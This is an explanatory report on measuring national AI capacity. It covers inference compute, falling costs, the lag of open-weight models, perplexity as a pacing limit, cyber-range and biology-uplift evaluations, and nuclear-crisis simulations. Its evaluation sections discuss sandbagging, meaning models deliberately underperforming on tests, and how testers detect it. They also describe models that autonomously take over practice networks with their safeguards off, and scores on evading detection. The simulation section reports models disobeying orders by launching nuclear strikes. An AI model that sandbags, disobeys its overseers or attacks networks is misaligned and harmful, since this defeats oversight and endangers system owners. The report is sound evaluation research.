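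Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as calculating speed. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a rival's chips improved like everyone else's, an intelligence agency that knew the rival's capacity at the start of that year but then tracked only calculating speed would end the year with an estimate little more than half the true figure.

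### How fast a lead loses its value

The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. A shorter account, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), compares this decline with the price of DNA sequencing, which fell about one-fourth as fast.

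The best-known example, which Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, comes from a multiple-choice science exam. OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 per cent in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a drop of about 725-fold in under 18 months. At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about 45-fold over that time, so planners should not treat the example as typical.

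The average fall in costs is still fast enough to weaken an advantage in computing. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a country with a seventh of its rival's computing can match the rival's present volume of work, at the present level of quality, after about nine months. A country with a tenth can do so in less than eleven months. This assumes that the weaker country gets the same savings, but some of them come from newer chips, which export controls may prevent it from obtaining.

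The leader gets the same savings and can use them to run more copies or develop better models. Its lead in computing therefore lasts longer when the aim is to outdo an opponent who is also improving, as in attacking and defending networks, where the seven-to-one ratio can persist. When the goal is fixed, such as breaking a particular code, the weaker side reaches it some months late.

Open-weight models spread capabilities to countries and groups that cannot train a leading model. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. Epoch AI's index of general capability shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in hacking at a longer six to seven months in October, when the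 leading open-weight model on its hacking index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Part of the difference comes from how analysts measure a lag, which is by finding when closed models first reached the open-weight model's score. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, about when the two closed models made their jump in hacking. After a jump like that, the lag grows by a month every month until an open-weight model makes the same jump. The published averages show no comparable jump in the general index at that point.

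Epoch AI's hacking index also draws mostly on tests of writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break in. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the leading closed models at finding flaws but does much worse at exploiting them. An index with more tests of finding flaws would give a shorter lag.

The order can even reverse, with an open model lagging closed ones less in hacking than in general ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed the earlier GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Its general ability resembled that of a closed model from December 2025, a lag of about six months, but its hacking ability matched one from February 2026, a lag of about four. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that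 AISI estimated the hacking lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair weaknesses before anyone can download a similar model without safeguards. A government should therefore plan around the shortest credible estimate for the relevant skill, which is the safest, rather than a single overall figure.

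### Measuring a country's AI capacity

Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of national computing resources. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing tokens, or some other useful output, at a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose until that capacity is running.

Epoch AI's study of Kimi K2.6 provides enough data for a rough example of the first. It estimates how many tokens per second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have produced with this model in late 2025. Blackwell chips made up about 40 per cent of AI computing, so dividing the estimate by 0.4 gives a crude world total. Multiplying that total by 72 per cent gives a figure for the United States, and multiplying it by 10 per cent gives one for China.

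| Tokens read and written per request | Blackwell chips worldwide | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 read, 1,000 written | 20 billion a second | 36 billion | 5 billion |
| 25,000 read, 1,000 written | 6 billion | 11 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 128,000 read, 1,000 written | 0.5 billion | 0.9 billion | 0.13 billion |

A National Inference Compute figure means little unless the type of task is known, because the task affects the result more than the country does. Short requests yield forty times as many tokens as very long ones, while the gap between the United States and China is about sevenfold. China's figure for short requests is therefore higher than the American figure for very long ones. Very long requests are closer to what AI agents need when they work through large bodies of text or code.

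*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing power produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones. A defence ministry would therefore have to decide which kind of model it needs before it could compare its computing power with a rival's.

Several inputs to the table are guesses. One is that every chip runs models as efficiently as a Blackwell, relative to its calculating speed, which probably overstates the performance of older chips. It is unclear how well China's own Huawei chips would perform. Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's large data centres has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, but that is a different measure of size from the table's. Customs records also miss smuggled chips and do not show who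 rents a computer once it is installed.

AI developers hold much of the missing information. Only they know how their closed models are built, how many tokens a chip produces with them, and how much of their computing power is used for training. Real performance can differ substantially from theory. When Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to match 111 test runs, the estimated output of one type of rack fell from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Developers could confidentially report the real figures for a few standard tasks to a government without revealing how their models work.

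Pruet and colleagues do not estimate mobilization latency for any country, but an example shows why it could matter. Suppose one country can produce 36 billion tokens a second for its government but needs 26 weeks to redirect its computers. Its adversary can produce only 5 billion a second but needs one week. The adversary will have produced more in total until about week 30, so it has the advantage in a short crisis.

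Spare capacity may be hard to find in such a crisis. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold, though it called the demand figures highly uncertain. A government that needed computing power quickly would probably have to take it from paying customers. It could find out how long that takes by running a drill of the legal orders, security checks and model installation with a cloud company.

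### Perplexity as a yardstick

Measures of computing might also help companies agree on how fast to proceed. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

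Suppose q is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average −ln q over a long text to get the error L, the quantity in the scaling law, and then compute

perplexity = e^L

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. L is attractive to anyone who wants to set limits because it falls fairly predictably as training compute rises, so a developer could estimate before a training run whether the new model would exceed a limit.

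Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error after it has learned to predict text.

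Evidence from other developers supports the first objection. Z.ai states on its page for *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws, but a limit on the base model's perplexity would have applied equally to both. In Lyptus Research's tests, the OpenAI model completed much longer tasks when it had more computing power for reasoning, although its perplexity did not change.

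Companies could also game a perplexity limit. They normally want high test scores, but a company close to the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction. It might do this with extra training that makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text without harming its useful skills. Inspectors could measure the base model before this training if they had access to it.

Both companies have a stake in which measure is chosen, because the choice helps determine who has to slow down first. Despite Kaplan's objections, perplexity could still give early notice that a much larger model is coming, and capability evaluations could then establish what that model can do.

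### OpenAI's letter to Congress

In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues left open whether computing will be decisive, and warned that a nation could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI future. In May, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the leaders of Congress that compute is "the most critical resource for a nation to determine its own future". Lehane asked them to secure "strategic compute" for the government, meaning a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff.

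OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answer because it sells the kind of model that the government would run on those machines, and more computing power would let the government use more of its products. Lehane supports the request by citing a mathematical discovery by an OpenAI model and a sharp rise in hacking ability. These examples are evidence that models have improved, but they don't show that the country with more computing power gains a decisive advantage from it.

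The comparison with America's Strategic Petroleum Reserve is also weaker than it looks, because oil keeps its value in storage while chips lose theirs quickly. If the world's stock of AI computing continues to grow 3.3-fold a year, a reserve that holds 1 per cent of it today will hold 0.3 per cent next year and less than 0.1 per cent the year after. Lehane acknowledges that the two cases differ and asks for computing that the government can refresh, which makes the reserve a recurring expense.

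There is still a reasonable case for the letter's practical request, because agencies that handle secrets need secure machines to run good models whether or not computing power decides national power. Lehane's example is Los Alamos, which could run OpenAI's o3 on secret work because it already had a suitable supercomputer. Having that machine in place had reduced the laboratory's mobilization latency, the second metric. A government could get some of the same benefit for less money through contracts that give it priority on commercial machines in an emergency, if those machines were secure enough.

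Developers are also spending heavily on computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. This is good evidence that the companies expect computing to be profitable. It is weaker evidence that computing power decides national power, since a company can profit from customers without giving its country an advantage over a rival.

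OpenAI could make its claim easier to believe by measuring how many more research problems the same model solves with ten times the inference compute, and by promising beforehand to publish the result even if the extra compute made little difference.

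## What controlled tests show about hacking and biology

Developers and government institutes already run experiments in which they fix a task and a computing budget in advance and count how often a model succeeds. Much of the public evidence concerns hacking and biology. A model can attack a practice network on its own, so testers can observe its hacking skill directly. In biology, the harder question is how much a model helps a person in a laboratory, which takes weeks to test with human volunteers.

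### How testers build an evaluation

Testers start with a task that stands in for the ability they want to measure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than thirty frontier systems, describes several kinds. The simplest are sets of questions that a computer marks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must exploit a weakness in a small computer system to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". A cyber range is a simulated network where an attacker must link many steps across several machines. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from the first look around to full control of a company's network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

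A model's score is easier to interpret when compared with human results. Experts, most of them with doctorates, averaged 38 per cent on AISI's open-ended biology questions, so a model that scores 50 per cent has beaten their average, even though the score looks low on its own. For hacking, AISI expresses a task's difficulty as the time a human expert would need, which it puts at 20 hours for The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that it timed real experts on over a third of its shorter tasks and used expert judgement to estimate the times for the rest.

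Testers then choose the tools and the computing budget, both of which are part of elicitation. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it run programs or split a job into parts. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised success on one set of software tasks by almost 40 per cent. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time, and up to 100 million on its ranges. Models were still improving when they reached the higher limit, so even results at that budget understate what they can do.

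The same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. AISI usually runs ten attempts, which is still a small sample. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a later version of the model completed it in six. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would complete three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often, so those two scores alone are not enough to conclude that the later version was better. The later version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, and this is stronger evidence of improvement.

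The method of scoring can make progress look smooth or sudden. Suppose an attack takes n steps in a row and the model gets each one right with probability r. Its chance of completing the whole attack is

r^n

For a 32-step attack, this comes to 3 per cent if r is 0.9, 38 per cent if r is 0.97 and 72 per cent if r is 0.99. A small improvement at each step can therefore look like a large one when testers count only finished attacks. In real attacks a model can also go back and try another route, which this calculation leaves out, but it is still a good reason to record partial progress as well. On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

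### From school puzzles to company networks

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reported "early warning" signs of rapid progress in skills that matter for national security. In less than a year, the company's Claude models went from solving under a quarter of a set of high-school hacking challenges to solving nearly all of them. On a harder public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third within five attempts, up from about 5 per cent for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. The company also wrote new challenges to check that the models had not simply seen the answers in training.

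No model could yet take over a whole network alone when Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University ran tests on simulated networks of about fifty machines. With tools that researchers had built for the purpose, however, Claude carried out an attack similar to a well-known theft of personal data from a credit agency. The models already had many of the separate skills but could not organise them into a long operation on their own. Anthropic expected that better reasoning might make such tools unnecessary.

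| Reported | Practice network | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 50 machines | Claude and others | None without special tools |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
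| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results in the table are not directly comparable because the networks differ, but the later networks are harder. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that such skills increasingly emerge without developers training for them, as a by-product of the general improvement that OpenAI and Anthropic also describe.

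Zero Energy was meant to be much harder than The Last Ones, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders left no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), they wanted to test whether a model could discover and exploit a route that nobody had planted. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months on the range, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

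GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model use. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and $429, so the update cut the cost by about 60 per cent. The median is a better guide to an attacker's likely cost than the fastest run, which was the one reported in headlines and took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. These results are direct evidence on one of OpenAI's twelve questions, how far AI reduces the resources needed for an attack, but they would be more useful alongside the cost of a human team attacking the same network.

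A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all twelve of its runs about one time in twenty, so twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that the model never fails. AISI counted only completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. That is fair if technical faults stopped the others, but it would overstate the model's success rate if the model had run out of time. Neither point changes the practical conclusion much, because an attacker can try again. Even the first version of Mythos Preview, at its measured rate of three successes in ten, would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

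### What the practice network lacked

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards before the test, so, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses, the result does not show that anyone with the public version can break into a real company. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent matter because attackers can rephrase and ask again, but a takeover needs many successful requests, and OpenAI also watches high-risk accounts.

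For defence planning, the version without safeguards is the right one to test. A state that steals a model or trains its own can remove the safeguards, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. AISI's July estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking is a poor guide to when they will match Astra. AISI warned that the estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

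A setup error also gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. AISI could measure how much this helped by correcting the error and rerunning the test. Until then, the result is firm evidence that the models can spread through a well-built network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they could have done so with only the intended access.

Zero Energy's most important difference from a real target was that nobody was defending it. A bank or a power company may have staff who watch for intruders and cut off suspicious accounts. On an undefended network, a model can make conspicuous mistakes for fifteen hours without being stopped. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. On evading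 detection, it scored 52 per cent, against the older model's 51. Zero Energy therefore tested the skills in which OpenAI's models had improved most, but required little evasion, in which they had hardly improved.

Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two testers may define "hardened" differently, which could explain the apparent conflict with the Zero Energy result. Zero Energy follows many good security practices but has no active defence.

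The definition of a hardened target matters because OpenAI's threshold depends on it. OpenAI considers a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rates both Astra models as Critical, and AISI considers its results consistent with that. Zero Energy bears mainly on the second criterion, and a reader who thinks a hardened target must include a security team could reasonably call the case unproven. Treating the models as Critical is still sensible for a company that has to choose safeguards.

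Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying in July that the field was "very far away from measuring" whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater's company sells realistic attack tests, but AISI made a similar point about its own ranges in April and has planned tests with live monitoring and incident response. Real attacks offer a partial check. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) describes how the NCSC reported a marked rise in November in AI-assisted attacks that exploited no new kinds of weakness.

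### How much warning the earlier tests gave

Anthropic's March 2025 report correctly predicted the direction of progress and identified the skill that models still lacked, but it gave no date. Thirteen months later, a model took over one of AISI's practice networks on its own. Readers could have used that time to repair computer systems, but only if they had taken the warning seriously while models were still failing.

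AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a human. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision roughly doubled the growth expected over one year, from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold.

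Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. In its June review, Epoch AI attributed Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend to its ability to exploit flaws; the model's practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A network owner who relied on the trend line would have had seven months less to prepare than expected. AISI had never presented the curve as a prediction, and had described its original eight-month estimate of the doubling time as an upper bound.

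By then, AISI was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models. Its set has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the small token budget. Without the limit on tokens, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Researchers call such a test saturated, meaning it can show that a model has passed a certain level but not by how much.

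Developers' own tests have the same problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis on a company blog, points out that the model scored only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or some of the older ones may have been in the model's training data. Either way, a government that saw only the perfect score would have learned little about how the model handles new software.

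On The Last Ones, step counts gave testers advance notice, since one model was averaging half the attack before any testers announced a complete one. They had no such notice on Zero Energy. AISI first tested it when models that could solve it already existed, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven attempts, but the underlying improvement may have been more gradual than these results suggest, for the reason given by the 32-step arithmetic.

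OpenAI gave the earliest public signal about Astra in August 2026, before the model's release, when it announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. AISI published its result on 1 December. On the same day, NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress had changed their risks. OpenAI's announcement gave defenders at least three more months of warning, but it was vaguer, and outsiders could not yet check it.

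### When a low score misleads

A high score on a hacking test is hard to fake because the model has to take over the network, but a low score has several possible explanations. Mythos Preview at first failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around the machinery of an industrial plant, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the part the range was designed to test. Its failure therefore didn't show how well it could attack industrial equipment.

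The tester may also have given the model too little help. AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimates the best that models can do, and it knowingly accepts this on its shorter tasks so that it can compare models fairly. That is reasonable for tracking a trend, but it would be a mistake in a test meant to show that a model is safe, where the tester should look for the strongest performance a determined adversary could get. Testers could run both kinds of test and publish the budget for each.

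A low score may also come from sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. AISI found that models can sometimes do this when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence that any did so spontaneously. The possibility of sandbagging would weaken a reassuring result from a later model, but it does not weaken the Zero Energy result, because the models succeeded. Testers can look for odd patterns, such as a model that solves hard tasks but fails easier ones that need the same skill, and check whether a small hint produces a suspiciously large improvement.

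### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

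Over eight weeks, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease as a stand-in. They received safety training and a short course in using AI, but no instruction in the techniques. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

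Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but this estimate is very uncertain because only nine people succeeded in total. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

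The researchers had planned for many more successes, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because the work proved much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. The result of "no significant difference" therefore leaves open whether AI made a difference.

Other measures favoured the group with AI. About 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. This difference of 13.5 percentage points fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was 17 points and was statistically significant. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion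 rate in 21.

The researchers then combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that AI helped. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the most reasonable reading is that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help, and that a large effect on the average task is unlikely.

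One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which might welcome a reassuring result. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The blind judging and the registered main measure also make it hard for any funder to influence the result.

### Good written answers and unfinished experiments

The models of that period looked far stronger on written tests. By late 2025, the best scored up to 60 per cent higher than human experts on AISI's biology questions and were up to 90 per cent better at advising on experiments that had gone wrong. People without scientific training who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus.

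That last figure is easy to misread because it compares odds, which are the number of successes for each failure. If 20 people in 100 could write a workable protocol with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54 in 100 with AI. If only a tenth of the people with a workable protocol could carry it out by hand, 2 in 100 would finish without AI and 5.4 in 100 with it. In two groups of 76, that is a difference of two or three people, which chance could easily hide. AI can therefore greatly help people write protocols while a laboratory trial shows no effect, even if AI makes nobody worse at the practical work.

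The trial's records suggest further reasons. Experts write most biology tests in technical language, and they know what to ask next when an answer looks wrong. A novice may not notice the mistake. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.

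Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense because some skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination, are easier to show than to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

Part of the gap may exist because participants didn't get as much help from the models as they could have. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Better-trained users might have got more from the same models, but people who used AI more heavily did not do measurably better at growing cells. Anthropic's smaller studies from early 2025 are consistent with these results. Novices with Claude wrote better plans for a simulated biological attack than novices without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that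 would have made it fail.

The trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. These simplifications probably raised the success rates of both groups. Their effect on the difference between the groups is less clear, since AI might help most with planning a whole project.

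### Decisions about biological thresholds

Developers had to act before this evidence existed. In March 2025, Anthropic judged that its models could not reliably guide a malicious novice through the practical steps of acquiring a biological weapon but were approaching the threshold for stronger safeguards. In May, it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards as a precaution. A month later, trial participants were using models from the same series.

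The trial estimated the average effect on ordinary volunteers, but a threshold of this kind concerns the worst plausible case, such as a patient and well-funded group that learns to use the model well. The trial therefore does not show that the precaution was unnecessary, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A missing filter could also contribute to an epidemic, which is a greater harm than the annoyance an unnecessary filter causes legitimate biologists.

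The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, so all of them are now more than a year old. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that already exist in some form. In November 2026, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden advance before it happened. AISI's experience with Zero Energy somewhat supports his doubt.

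Developers could base these decisions on better evidence by repeating the trial with current models. A task that almost nobody completes provides little evidence about uplift, even with many participants. In the first trial, growing cells was more informative because about half the novices managed it without AI, so a model could make a visible difference. Developers could run a smaller trial whenever the leading models change substantially, using tasks of that difficulty and counting the steps each person completes.

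## What simulations show about strategy, forecasting and human secrets

Nobody can mark a decision in an international crisis right or wrong the way testers can check whether a model has taken over a practice network. Most researchers who study strategy therefore put language models in charge of imaginary states and record the models' choices. This measures what a model tends to do more than what it can do, so it only partly answers OpenAI's question about what would let AI outdo people at strategy. Forecasts are easier to score because researchers can eventually compare them with what happened. Tests of whether AI can work out what a rival government is hiding are harder to score because the answer may stay secret for decades.

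### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

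In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a large but limited nuclear campaign, and a rule that randomly made some moves more violent, to represent accidents, turned them into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and after a nuclear threat or strike the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

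GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, the chance of all six wins falling in deadline games would be about 3 per cent. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them to otherwise identical ones, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

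The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Continued escalation was therefore a good strategy for a model that detected this pattern. Real leaders can't count on gaining ground by using a nuclear weapon, so the 95 per cent figure reflects the design of the game as well as the models.

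### Why other tests find less escalation

League and Dawson (2026) expected similar results in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, where they put AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, even when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

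League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may drive escalation more than the model's character does. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they quote, instead blame training texts full of deterrence theory with little about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Both could be partly true, since an instruction to win might bring out whatever a model has learned about winning.

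Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, using single questions instead of a game. They tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Half of the scenarios were crises in which the model had to choose between recommending no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, shuffled the options and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

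In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended using a nuclear weapon in more than 2 per cent of its answers.

Payne's figure of 95 per cent is higher partly because each game contained about 31 choices on average. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include at least one use. Reaching 95 per cent would take a chance of about 9 per cent per choice, so the rest of the difference must come from the models, the rules or the pressure that builds up as a game goes on.

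### Sensitivity to wording and repetition

Jensen and colleagues asked the models each crisis question five times, and the models often changed their advice. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A defence ministry that asked a model only once would therefore learn little about what the model usually recommends.

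The country that models advised affected their choices more than the wording of the scenario did. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Not all of the differences between countries are mistakes, since states have different nuclear policies. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers written for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

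Earlier studies found similar instability. Jensen and colleagues cite one in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which all five models escalated at first but rarely took violent or nuclear actions. It also describes a 2025 study in which some of the twelve models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

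### Comparisons with people

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of American students in four crisis exercises. The exercises covered the Middle East, tension over Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent.

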